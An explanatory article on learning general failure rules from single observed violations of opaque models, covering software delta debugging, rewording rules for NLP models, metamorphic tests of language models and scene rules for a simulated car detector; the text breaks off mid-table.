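# From observed violations to general rules: learning when an opaque deep-learning system fails

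## What it means to generalise from a violation to a rule

A deep-learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on a large set of examples. Such systems label photographs, answer questions and drive cars. Nobody writes down the conditions that determine their decisions, and even engineers who can inspect the weights can seldom tell from them why a system made a particular decision. So when a system makes a decision it should not have made, its users and regulators start with one case and want to know what kind of failure it was and when it will happen again.

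Generalising from a violation to a rule means replacing a single case with a general condition. Researchers in software testing and machine learning have developed several ways to do this without examining the model's internals, and the same few terms can describe them all. A *violation* is a single observed decision that breaks a stated requirement, such as a wrong label, an illegal manoeuvre or a forbidden answer. A *rule* is a condition on inputs or situations that is meant to identify where violations occur. It may be a logical formula, a sentence or a trained classifier. A tester with *black-box access* can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights or internal activity. In testing, the *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is a violation. It may be a person, a law, a reference answer or a simulator's collision check.

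### One failure, many rules

A very small program illustrates the difficulty well because its correct rule is known. The Debugging Book, an interactive textbook on finding faults in software, contains a calculator whose square-root function is designed to crash whenever the input x is from −42 to −12 inclusive. The calculator is not a neural network and serves only to show the arithmetic. If x can be any whole number from −100 to 100, then 31 of the 201 possible inputs crash the function. Those 31 inputs are its *failure region*, the set of all inputs on which a system commits a given kind of violation.

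Suppose a tester knows only that the input −20 causes a crash. The rules "exactly −20" and "every input" both fit this observation. Even if the tester considers only rules of the form "x lies between a and b", there are 81 possible lower ends and 121 possible upper ends, so 9,801 rules include −20.

Testers compare candidate rules on three measures. *Precision* is the share of inputs matching the rule that are violations. *Recall* is the share of all violations that match the rule; some papers call it "error coverage". *Support* is the share of all inputs that match the rule. It is called "coverage" in the literature on anchors, which are rules that explain single predictions.

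| Rule | Inputs matched | Precision | Recall | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −20 | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/31 ≈ 3% | 1/201 ≈ 0.5% |
| x from −25 to −15 | 11 | 11/11 = 100% | 11/31 ≈ 35% | 11/201 ≈ 5% |
| x from −42 to −12 | 31 | 31/31 = 100% | 31/31 = 100% | 31/201 ≈ 15% |
| x is negative | 100 | 31/100 = 31% | 31/31 = 100% | 100/201 ≈ 50% |
| any x | 201 | 31/201 ≈ 15% | 31/31 = 100% | 201/201 = 100% |

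The rule "x is negative" raises 69 false alarms, while "x from −25 to −15" raises none but misses 20 crashes. The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a tester can find them. To check precision, the tester uses a *generator* to produce new inputs that match the rule, then counts how many lead to violations. To check recall, the tester has to look for violations among all the inputs the rule leaves out, which for "x from −25 to −15" means the other 190. A tester can run the calculator on all 201 inputs and measure both exactly. Nobody can list every photograph or every traffic situation, so for real systems precision and recall are estimated from samples, and small samples give rough estimates.

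Methods that favour precision can leave most violations undescribed. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, learned readable rules that predict the mistakes of two neural question-answering systems, and discarded any rule that was less than 60% accurate on held-out cases. For ViLBERT, which answers questions about pictures, the remaining 404 rules together covered 14.1% of the errors. For RoBERTa, which they tested on common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8%. They chose to favour precision because a developer who wants to understand a weakness gains more from a few precisely defined groups of errors than from a vague description of all of them. A regulator who wants to know how often a system will misbehave would have less use for rules like ViLBERT's, which leave out most of the errors.

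All these figures depend on the oracle. The calculator's oracle counts only crashes as failures. Outside the faulty range, the function replaces x with 1 before it starts, so it returns 1 as the square root of 44, and this passes. If the oracle checked the answer, x = 1 would be the only whole number from 0 to 100 on which the function succeeds. The choice of oracle also affects the rules learned for neural systems. Several of the rules that Gao and colleagues learned for ViLBERT pointed to questions beginning with "where". In one case, the system answered "field" and the reference answer was "soccer field". Gao and colleagues attributed these violations to the scoring method, not the model.

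### Where a rule gets its generality

One failure is not enough to choose among 9,801 rules. The additional information can come from variations on the failing case, comparison with cases that pass, or background knowledge.

Variation is the most direct of these. The tester moves away from −20 in both directions and notes where the crashes stop. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) automates this. The procedure starts at a failing input and moves in a chosen direction by a fixed step while the program keeps failing. When an input passes, the procedure turns back and halves the step, and it keeps turning and halving until it is close to the edge of the region. Searches in several directions produce a set of failing points near the boundary, and the shape they enclose approximates the failure region.

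Passing cases shorten the search. If the tester knows that −100 and 4 both pass, only 1,920 of the 9,801 rules remain. Passes closer to the edge of the region leave far fewer, and passes at −43 and −11 leave only 207. With −100 and 4 as outer limits, repeated halving finds both ends of the region in at most twelve further runs.

Twelve runs suffice only because the tester has assumed that the crashes form one unbroken stretch. Huang and colleagues assume the same in more dimensions, namely a single failure region that is convex, meaning without dents or gaps, and they concede that this may be too strong for many practical programs. Testers distinguish three shapes that failures can take, and Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, illustrate each with a faulty program that takes two numbers, x and y:

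- In a *block* pattern the failures fill a compact area. The example program computes the wrong result only when x and y both lie between 0 and 10.
- In a *strip* pattern they fill a long, narrow band. The programmer wrote "y ≤ 0" where "y ≤ 1" was correct, so the program goes wrong for values of y just above 0 up to 1, whatever x is.
- In a *point* pattern they lie scattered. A wrong sign affects only inputs where x and y are both multiples of 4.

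Searching for edges does not work for the point pattern. If −20 had failed because it is a multiple of 4, its neighbours −21 and −19 would have passed, and the tester would have concluded that only −20 fails. There are 51 multiples of 4 from −100 to 100, so that rule would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1 in 51.

Several of the studies that Chen and colleagues review found that failures tend to cluster in contiguous regions, and the researchers who named the three patterns thought blocks and strips were more common than points. These findings are encouraging for generalising from one failure, but they come from conventional programs, many of them numerical. It is not obvious what "contiguous" should mean for a neural network. The number −21 is next to −20, but someone has to choose a way of describing photographs or sentences before we can say which ones are neighbours.

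That choice is already background knowledge, and every method needs some. If any set of inputs could be the rule, then 2²⁰⁰ sets would contain −20, and we would learn nothing about −22 from a test at −21. Machine-learning researchers call the restriction that makes generalisation possible an *inductive bias*. It reduces the number of candidate rules but doesn't show that the remaining rule is right. In the 1980s, however, one branch of AI research worked on problems where background knowledge could show that a rule was right.

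*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a method that learns a general rule from one example and can justify that rule. The method also needs a *domain theory*, a set of facts and rules about the subject. The paper's first worked case is learning when one object can safely stand on another. The example is a red box, with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, on top of a blue end table. According to the theory, weight is volume times density, an end table weighs 5 by default, and an object may stand on anything heavier than itself.

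The method first proves that the example is safe. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The proof doesn't use the colours, so the rule leaves them out. The method then goes back through the proof and replaces each particular value with the condition that the step required. Any volume and density would work as long as their product was below 5. The resulting rule is that x can stand on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5.

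If the theory is true, this rule has a precision of 100%, and confirming it requires no stacking trials. Its recall is lower because the example's definition of a safe stack also admits any pair in which the lower object is not fragile, and the proof leaves those pairs out by following only the branch about weight. Mitchell and colleagues note that the method gives a sufficient condition for the concept, but usually not a necessary one.

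A tester with only black-box access to an opaque network cannot construct such a proof, because the tester has no theory of how the network gets from input to output. The weights and the arithmetic that connects them would provide a complete theory, but for a large network it would be what Mitchell and colleagues call intractable. Their example is chess, whose rules determine whether an opening move is good, although nobody could carry out the derivation. They also discuss incomplete theories, such as economic theory, which cannot be used to prove why a share doubled in price but does suggest that the company's cash in hand matters and that the president's middle initial does not. Knowledge about an opaque system can likewise suggest which features of an input are worth trying, but only tests can show whether they matter.

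### The loop from software debugging

Software engineers had a practical reason to automate such tests well before deep learning. In July 1999, the Mozilla web browser's developers had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had yet simplified, and they offered volunteers rewards to help. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presented *delta debugging*, an algorithm that automates this work.

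The algorithm cuts the failing input in half and runs the program on each half. If one half still fails, the algorithm discards the other and continues. If neither fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone and the input without that piece. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A still smaller failing input may exist, but ruling that out would require trying all 2ⁿ combinations of n elements. Zeller's preprint, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, applies the algorithm to a web page that crashed Mozilla when printed. In one example, the algorithm reduces a 40-character tag for a selection menu to `<SELECT>`. In the full case study, it reduced 896 lines of the page to one and 95 user actions to three, with 139 automatic test runs in 35 minutes.

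The short input suggests the rule that printing any page containing `<SELECT>` crashes the browser. Delta debugging does not test this rule, because every input it tries is a fragment of the one page that failed. *Learning Circumstances of Software Failures* (2021), the abstract of a talk, illustrates the missing step with a program that fails on the input "((4))". One technique, DDSET, uses a grammar of valid inputs to generalise this to any expression in double parentheses. Another, Alhazen, looks for properties such as the length of the input or the numerical value in it. Double parentheses, length and value are different explanations of the same failure, and distinguishing between them requires new inputs. If the program also failed on a long expression in single parentheses, for instance, that would be evidence against the double-parentheses explanation.

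Alhazen is the work of Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *When Does My Program Do This* and evaluated it with inputs for the search tools find and grep, the game NetHack and a JavaScript transpiler. It turns the search for a rule into a loop:

1. Run the program on some inputs and let the oracle label each run as a failure or a pass.
2. Use the grammar to break each input into features, such as which function it calls or how large its number is, and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features, that separates failures from passes.
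3. Read the conditions off the tree and use the grammar as a generator, to write new inputs that put those conditions to the test.
4. Run the program on the new inputs and label the results.
5. Fit the tree again to all the inputs so far, and repeat.

The Debugging Book starts the loop with two calculator inputs, the square root of −16, which crashes, and the square root of 4, which does not. With a limit of 20 rounds, the loop produces a decision tree that predicts a crash when the function is the square root, x is at most −11.787, its absolute value is at most 42.7, and its leading digit is at most 4. For whole numbers, the tree identifies exactly the 31 inputs that crash. For decimals, it is slightly too broad, since −11.9 and −42.5 match its conditions but do not crash. More rounds with inputs near the boundaries could reduce these errors.

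The features available for writing a rule limit how well it can describe a failure. *Semantic Debugging* (2024) describes Avicenna, a successor to Alhazen that can also relate parts of an input to one another. In one example, Avicenna finds within three rounds that a program fails when a message's stated length exceeds the actual length of its contents. A decision tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed number would need a separate branch for every possible length. On 24 bugs, Avicenna's diagnoses were one-eighth as long as Alhazen's, with comparable precision and higher recall.

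The loop works so well on software because its two difficult steps, producing valid inputs and recognising failures, can be automated. A grammar can generate thousands of valid inputs, and a crash is a clear sign of failure. Photographs have no such grammar, and only someone who knows the right label for a photograph can detect a wrong one.

### Rules that predict, rules that state a cause, and imitations of the model

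One condition in the calculator's tree concerns leading digits, which have nothing to do with the fault. Every number from 12 to 42 begins with 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the condition doesn't lower the rule's precision or recall, and no further test of the calculator could count against it. A perfect fit to the data shows only that a rule is *predictive*, meaning that the cases that match it tend to be violations. It doesn't show that the rule is *causal*, meaning that changing the condition while holding everything else fixed would change the outcome.

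Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description*, illustrate the same problem with tests of an online shop. They suppose that the shop crashes whenever a customer adds a certain product to the cart twice and then removes it. Every valid test also opens a session and logs in, so an exact description of the failing tests includes these irrelevant steps. Yaacov and colleagues therefore require only that a rule accept every failing test and reject every passing one. It may either accept or reject sequences that the shop could never execute. This freedom allows shorter rules, and they look for the shortest. They acknowledge that their definition still allows poor rules, such as "more logins than logouts, and the product added twice and then removed".

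To find a cause, a tester has to change one thing and watch the result. A second form of delta debugging does this systematically by shrinking the failing input while enlarging a passing one, until the two differ as little as possible. For Mozilla, seven tests narrowed the difference to a single character, the opening bracket of `<SELECT>`, without which the browser has no tag to process. Zeller calls such a difference the cause of the failure. This is true in a narrow sense, because the browser crashes on that particular page with the character and not without it. But the tester cannot tell from this character which line of the browser's code is faulty or which other pages will cause a crash.

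Whether a rule must identify the cause of the violations or only predict them depends on what people want to do with it. Often they want a *patch*, a change to the system that stops the violations the rule describes. Gao and colleagues found that when a question to ViLBERT began with "what" and asked about a "letter", the answer was wrong 82.7% of the time. From this and similar rules, they inferred that the model cannot read text in images. They then used 40 of the rules to pick out such questions and passed them to a second system built to read text, which raised accuracy on the official test set from 69.64% to 69.82%. A patch that only redirects questions needs only a rule that predicts violations. Developers who want to fix the weakness itself need to know the cause, since otherwise they might train the model on more questions containing the word "letter" and still leave it unable to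 read a street sign. Gao and colleagues warn that people who inspect errors by hand can mistake a feature for the root cause when it is just as common among correct answers.

*Rule extraction* also derives rules from neural networks, but it looks for a set of if-then rules that imitates the whole model, including both its correct outputs and its errors. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, judge such a set chiefly by its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which it gives the same label as the network, and by how few and how short its rules are. Their method uses the activity of the network's inner layers. Other methods, called pedagogical, treat the network as a black box and learn only from its outputs.

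Fidelity is a poor measure of how well a description identifies violations. It doesn't use an oracle, so a faithful copy reproduces the network's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. A description can also have high fidelity and miss every mistake. For the calculator, the description "it never crashes" agrees with the program on 170 of 201 inputs, a fidelity of 85%, but its recall is zero. If a network errs on one input in a hundred, a rule set with 99% fidelity could disagree with it on exactly those inputs.

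## Rewording rules for text classifiers and question-answering models

A model that answers a question correctly should also answer it correctly when the question is reworded. When it doesn't, the tester has found a violation and knows which change of wording produced it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turned single violations of this kind into search-and-replace rules, such as "replace *color* with *colour*". These rules are still worth studying, even though the models they were tested on are long out of date, because anyone with a collection of sentences can easily check a rule by making the replacement and running the model again.

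### From one flipped question to a rule

The method starts with a question that the model answers correctly, then generates paraphrases and gives them to the model until the answer changes. One of the models answered questions about photographs by choosing among four options. It correctly chose pink for "What color is the tray?" but chose green for "Which color is the tray?" Ribeiro and colleagues use the term *semantically equivalent adversary* for a sentence that keeps the meaning of the original but changes the model's prediction.

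The paraphrases come from translation software that turns the sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. The software also gives each result a probability, which the method uses to judge whether the meaning has survived. Raw probabilities would mislead here, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide its probability among them. The method therefore compares the probability of the paraphrase x′ with the probability of getting the original sentence x back:

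S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score S is at least 0.0008, a cut-off that Ribeiro and colleagues derived from crowd workers' judgements. A paraphrase can therefore pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original.

The method then turns the difference between the two questions into candidate rules. The shortest is "what → which". Others include a neighbouring word, such as "what color → which color", or replace a word with its part of speech, such as "what NOUN → which NOUN", which also covers "what kind" and "what resource". Every flipped sentence adds candidates to the list.

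Many candidate rules are too broad. For example, "What → which" would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The method drops any rule that preserves the meaning of fewer than 90% of the sentences it changes, so it drops this one but keeps the narrower "What NOUN → which NOUN".

People will read only a limited number of rules, so the method picks a small set. It starts with the rule whose flips have the highest total score S, then repeatedly adds the rule that contributes most on sentences the set does not yet flip. Once "what NOUN → which NOUN" is in the set, "what color → which color" contributes nothing, because the broader rule already flips the same sentences. Choosing rules one at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest total possible for a set of that size. Finally, a person reads the chosen rules and keeps those that describe real bugs.

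When Ribeiro and colleagues applied "what NOUN → which NOUN" to other questions about pictures, the model's answer about a floor changed from "wood" to "marble", and its answer about a jet changed from "gray" to "white". They thought this probably happened because the model had never seen a question that began with "which". All the questions in its training data began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how".

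### How many answers the rules flipped

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the model for pictures, one that answers questions about a paragraph of text, and one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They measured each rule by its *flip rate*, the share of all correctly handled validation sentences that the model gets wrong after the replacement.

| Rule | Task | Example of a flip | Flip rate |
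|---|---|---|---|
| what NOUN → which NOUN | Pictures | "What kind of floor is it?": wood → marble | 3.9% |
| color → colour | Pictures | "What color is the tray?": pink → green | 2.2% |
| what NOUN → which NOUN | Paragraphs | "What health problem did Tesla have in 1879?": nervous breakdown → relations | 1% |
| ? → ?? | Paragraphs | "How long is the Rhine?": 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| is → was | Reviews | "Ray Charles is legendary": positive → negative | 4% |
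| movie → film | Reviews | "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked": negative → positive | 2% |
| film → movie | Reviews | "Excellent film": positive → negative | 1% |

The last two rules reverse each other. In the published examples, "film" always pushes the prediction towards positive and "movie" towards negative, so both rules could be explained by the classifier treating "film" as the more favourable word. Each flip shows that the wording caused that particular error, but a person still has to find what several rules have in common.

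To see whether people could find such rules unaided, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. For each task, each participant wrote up to ten rules, seeing immediately how many mistakes each rule caused, and then chose which of 20 generated rules to accept. The participants' own rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of correct review classifications, while the generated rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Writing rules took about 17 minutes for the picture task and 13 for the review task, while judging the generated rules took about 10 and 5.

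### Cheap precision and an uncertain oracle

A rewording rule can generate the sentences used to test it. The tester finds every sentence that contains the words on the left of the arrow, replaces those words with the ones on the right, and counts the model's wrong answers. Nobody has to label the new sentences, since the correct answer to the original should still be correct. Measuring precision therefore takes one extra run of the model per matching sentence.

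The flip rate divides by all correctly handled sentences, while precision divides only by those that match the rule. Nearly every question contains a question mark, so for "? → ??" both are about 3%. If one picture question in ten contained the word "color", a flip rate of 2.2% for "color → colour" would mean a precision of 22%. Developers can use the flip rate to judge how much damage a rule could do overall, but the risk to a user who writes "colour" is given by the precision.

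Recall can't be measured directly because nobody can list every way of rewording a sentence, but a second experiment gives some idea of what the method misses. Crowd workers had ten attempts each at rewording correctly answered picture questions so that the meaning stayed the same but the answer changed. They succeeded in 101 of 300 trials. In 38 of those 101, people who looked through the method's five best paraphrases of the same question found none that worked. For reviews, the same was true of 40 of the 76 successful trials. The translation software tends to keep the structure of a sentence, whereas one worker turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?"

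All of these measurements depend on the rewording preserving the meaning, and the automatic check for this was unreliable. Every generated rule had passed the 90% filter, yet the experts accepted on average only 8.7 of the 20 rules for questions about pictures. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", but "What is on the table?" and "What is in the table?" can have different right answers. The experts accepted 17.3 of the 20 rules for reviews, where the standard is looser. "Is → was" changes the meaning of a sentence, but seldom whether a review is favourable.

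Later work had the same problem. In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) collected replacement rules by examining the internals of one review classifier, then used them against two others without examining theirs. They required each new word to be close to the old one in a numerical representation of word meanings and plausible in context according to a language model. Their list of successful rules still includes "first NOUN → second NOUN". The pair probably passed these checks because "first" and "second" occur in similar contexts, but "the first speaker broke" and "the second speaker broke" describe different events.

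### Does repairing one weakness repair others?

Ribeiro and colleagues also used the rules to patch the models. They took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for the picture model and 16 for the review classifier, applied them to the training data, and retrained each model on the original and reworded sentences together. On validation sentences reworded with the same rules, the picture model's error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and the review classifier's fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. On the original wording, the picture model's error rate changed from 44.4% to 45.7% and the review classifier's from 22.1% to 21.3%, both within the variation that retraining causes.

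So the patch worked on new sentences, but these were reworded only in ways the model had trained on. The experiment did not test whether a model retrained to ignore some changes of wording would also learn to ignore others, as a developer would hope. For example, the picture model had also changed an answer when "What kind of meat is on the boy's plate?" became "What sort of meat is on the boy's plate?", and none of the four rules covers that replacement.

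Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, did test whether such training carries over. They used models for *natural language inference*, which read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made difficult pairs with two rules. One swaps the subject and object, as in "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog", and the right answer is usually "contradiction". The other attaches the same adjective to different nouns, as in "a red car passes a bus" and "a car passes a red bus", and the right answer is usually "neither". Seven models mostly answered that the second sentence followed from the first. They then retrained one of the models, ESIM, adding 20,000 examples of one type in each pass through the training data.

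| Examples added in training | Correct on swapped subject and object | Correct on moved adjective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Swapped subject and object | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Moved adjective | 1.0% | 99.6% |

Each repair worked almost completely for its own type but barely helped with the other. Training on swaps also raised the share of "contradiction" answers from 9.6% to 26.9% when an adjective had moved, where that answer is usually wrong. This suggests that the model had not learned to read sentence structure. People also called only 84% of a sample of 100 swapped pairs contradictions, so a model that answers "contradiction" 99.1% of the time has probably learned to recognise the rule that made the pairs.

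Unlike rewording rules, which preserve meaning and should not affect the model's output, these rules change the meaning in ways the model should detect. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about rewording, but it is a good reason not to assume that a patch fixes failures beyond those covered by the rule that produced it.

Retraining doesn't always repair the weakness it targets. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 study in which Liu and colleagues retrained inference and question-answering models on samples from several collections of difficult examples. Accuracy improved greatly on examples involving negation but hardly changed on misspellings. For numerical reasoning, the models improved on the difficult examples but got worse on the original data.

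Training on many kinds of rewording at once may work better. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that small language models trained to give the same answer to varied paraphrases became about as consistent as much larger ones. Developers who do this don't need a rule, but they also don't learn which changes of wording caused the failures.

### Rewording and current language models

Large language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt, still change their answers when the wording changes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how often this happens and how much of it comes from the models themselves.

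*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Its check on meaning was much stricter than the translation score of 2018. A language model confirmed that each paraphrase asked for the same information, a second model confirmed that each version implied the other, and human annotators judged the meaning to be the same in 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. Accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across all wordings. The grade for the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority grade for 13.9% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

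This affects how we should read the 2018 flip rates, because those experiments began with sentences the model handled correctly. They counted the answers that a rewording made wrong, but not those it corrected. A rule that flips 4% of correct answers might also correct a similar number of wrong ones. In that case, users would still get inconsistent answers, but the rewording would not make the model less accurate overall.

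Larger models were more consistent. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of school mathematics problems with mismatched grades fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Letting the models reason at length before answering also reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the tests closest to the 2018 rules. A *metamorphic relation* specifies how a model's output should respond to a given change in its input. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should leave the answer the same. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of tests reported a violation. The rate was 19% for replacing words with synonyms, 17% for paraphrasing,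 15% for switching between active and passive voice, and 10% for changing the tense.

Some of those violations have nothing to do with wording. One of the 36 relations gives the model the same input again, unchanged, and it failed in 10% of tests. The relations ran on different mixtures of tasks and inputs, so we can't subtract 10 points from the other rates, but a rate of 10% for changes of tense is weak evidence that tense matters. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises the same problem for models that grade other models' answers, since they can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Cho and colleagues consider randomness a minor concern. They repeated the failing tests until each had run ten times, and 62% failed in more than half of the runs.

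The oracle caused more trouble. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 reported violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real. Sometimes the rewording had changed the meaning or made the text unreadable, as when a misspelling rule turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases the scoring program marked two answers as different when they agreed. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

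*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity to wording. Across seven models and 12 prompt templates, performance varied much less when a language model judged the answers than when a program looked for an exact match. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that these judges' verdicts also change with the wording of the grading instructions.

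In the most recent test, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in what four language models chose to deal with first in a described situation when the prompts were reworded. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and 262 of the new versions passed checks on meaning and wording. The result concerns overall rates, which can hide individual choices that changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The paper also warns that other rewordings might still have an effect.

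None of these studies repeats the 2018 procedure. Cho and colleagues took their relations from earlier papers, and Faghih and colleagues measured how often free paraphrases changed an answer but did not look for replacements that the flipped questions shared. It is therefore unclear whether a short list of rules like "what NOUN → which NOUN" would still account for many of a current model's inconsistent answers, or whether the remaining flips are too scattered for any such list to cover.

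## Scene rules for an object detector in simulation

A tester can reword a question and still know the right answer. Photographs are harder to vary and check, but a driving simulator can generate new traffic scenes to the tester's specifications and already records the position of every car in them.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues used such scenes to find out when a neural network fails to detect cars (*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, 2019). They tested SqueezeDet, which draws a box around each car it finds, on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. SqueezeDet is long out of date, but the study covered the whole process, from learning a rule from failing images to using it to generate new images. It also compared rules learned with and without access to the network's internals.

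### How a scene program limits the possible rules

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program gives ranges of values for features of a scene, and the software draws any number of random scenes from those ranges. In one of the study's four scenarios, a car sticks out from a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. The program puts the camera car at a fixed point on the game's map and sets the time between 6:00 and 18:00. It places the other car at a random visible spot on the island, turned up to 90 degrees either way from the camera car's heading. The other car must also be fully in view, in the right half of the view, and 5 to 20 metres away. Anything the program doesn't specify varies over its full range, including 14 kinds of weather, 14 car models and any colour.

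Every image therefore comes with the list of values that produced it, and a rule can use only what is on that list. "The other car is less than 10 metres away" is a possible rule, but "a shadow falls across the other car" is not, because no feature records shadows. Testers can extend the list if they know what to add. For instance, Kim and colleagues calculated the distance between two cars from the coordinates because the game does not report it.

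The oracle compares the detector's boxes with the true ones. A box is right if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Each image then gets an *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × right boxes / (2 × right boxes + wrong boxes + missed cars)

An image passes if its score is above 0.8. With three cars in the scene, missing one gives a score of exactly 0.8, so the image fails. With four cars, missing one gives 6/7, or about 0.86, so the image passes even if the missed car is the one cutting in ahead. This may partly explain why only 10.4% of images failed in the one scenario with four cars, compared with 28–38% in the others.

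### Splitting the scenes with a decision tree

For each scenario, Kim and colleagues drew 950 scenes to learn rules from and another 950 to test them on. One of their two rule learners was a decision tree, as in Alhazen's loop. The tree learner starts with all the scenes in one group and picks the question that best separates failures from passes.

A common way to compare questions is by the *Gini impurity* of the groups they produce, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group's scenes that fail. It is 0 if all scenes have the same outcome and 0.5 if half fail. Suppose 35 of 100 scenes fail, which gives an impurity of 0.455. The question "is the other car within 11 metres?" might divide them into 40 near scenes with 28 failures and 60 far scenes with 7. The impurities of these groups are 0.42 and 0.21, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.29. The learner tries every feature and threshold,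 keeps the question with the lowest average, and repeats the search inside each group until no question lowers the impurity enough.

Each path through the finished tree is a rule made of conditions joined by "and". Failures were the minority, so Kim and colleagues adjusted the weights of the two outcomes. Without this adjustment, a tree can score well by predicting that almost every scene will pass.

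### Growing an anchor from one case

The other learner starts from a single case. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the same three researchers who devised the rewording rules, describes a method for explaining one prediction of a black-box model. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the case meets and that keeps the prediction almost always the same when the other features change. For example, suppose a review classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. The words "not" and "bad" are an anchor if the label almost always stays positive when the method replaces the other words.

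Let x be the case, f(x) the model's prediction for it, and A a set of conditions that x meets. D is a distribution of variations on x, and D(z | A) is the distribution of those variations z that also meet A. The precision of A is the probability that a variation keeps the prediction:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(z | A)

Nobody can calculate this exactly for an arbitrary model, so the definition allows for sampling error. A is an anchor if

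P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. If several sets of conditions qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage among variations from D. The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every variation matches.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding one more condition that x meets.
3. Draw variations for each candidate, run the model on them, and keep an interval of plausible values for the candidate's precision.
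4. Draw further variations for the candidate with the highest estimate and for the rival whose interval reaches highest. Stop when the rival's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower limit.
5. If the leader's interval still includes τ, keep sampling until it lies wholly above or below. If it lies above, the rule is an anchor. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 4 reduces the number of model runs by using them on the closest comparisons between candidates. The full method keeps the ten best candidates in each round, because a poor first condition could otherwise spoil the rest of the search. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of x always qualifies, although such a rule is useless. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default code looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, which takes longer to calculate.

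Anchors tend to be precise but narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on three tables of personal records, with three models for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, while average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

Applying this directly to the detector would have meant rendering a new image for every variation, which Kim and colleagues judged too inefficient. Instead, they trained a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from the scene's features whether the detector would succeed, and grew the anchors on its predictions. The 95% requirement applies to the forest, so an anchor can satisfy it even where the forest is wrong about the detector. Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, warn that such stand-in models capture average behaviour well but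 often miss what happens in small subgroups. They also note that continuous features must be cut into bands before anchors can use them. A threshold such as 8.84 metres may therefore be the edge of a band rather than the distance at which the detector's behaviour changes.

### The failure rules and the new scenes

Kim and colleagues built anchors from up to 50 cases of each outcome. From each learner they kept the rule with the highest precision on the test scenes, breaking ties by coverage, then brevity. They added each failure rule to the Scenic program as constraints, drew 500 new scenes, and counted how many led to failures. The table gives the most successful rule for each scenario.

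| Scenario | Failure rule | Failing images, original program | Failing images, refined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic island: one car sticks out into the road | Other car within 8.84 m, x coordinate at most −200.76, model PRANGER | 34.7% | 87.2% |
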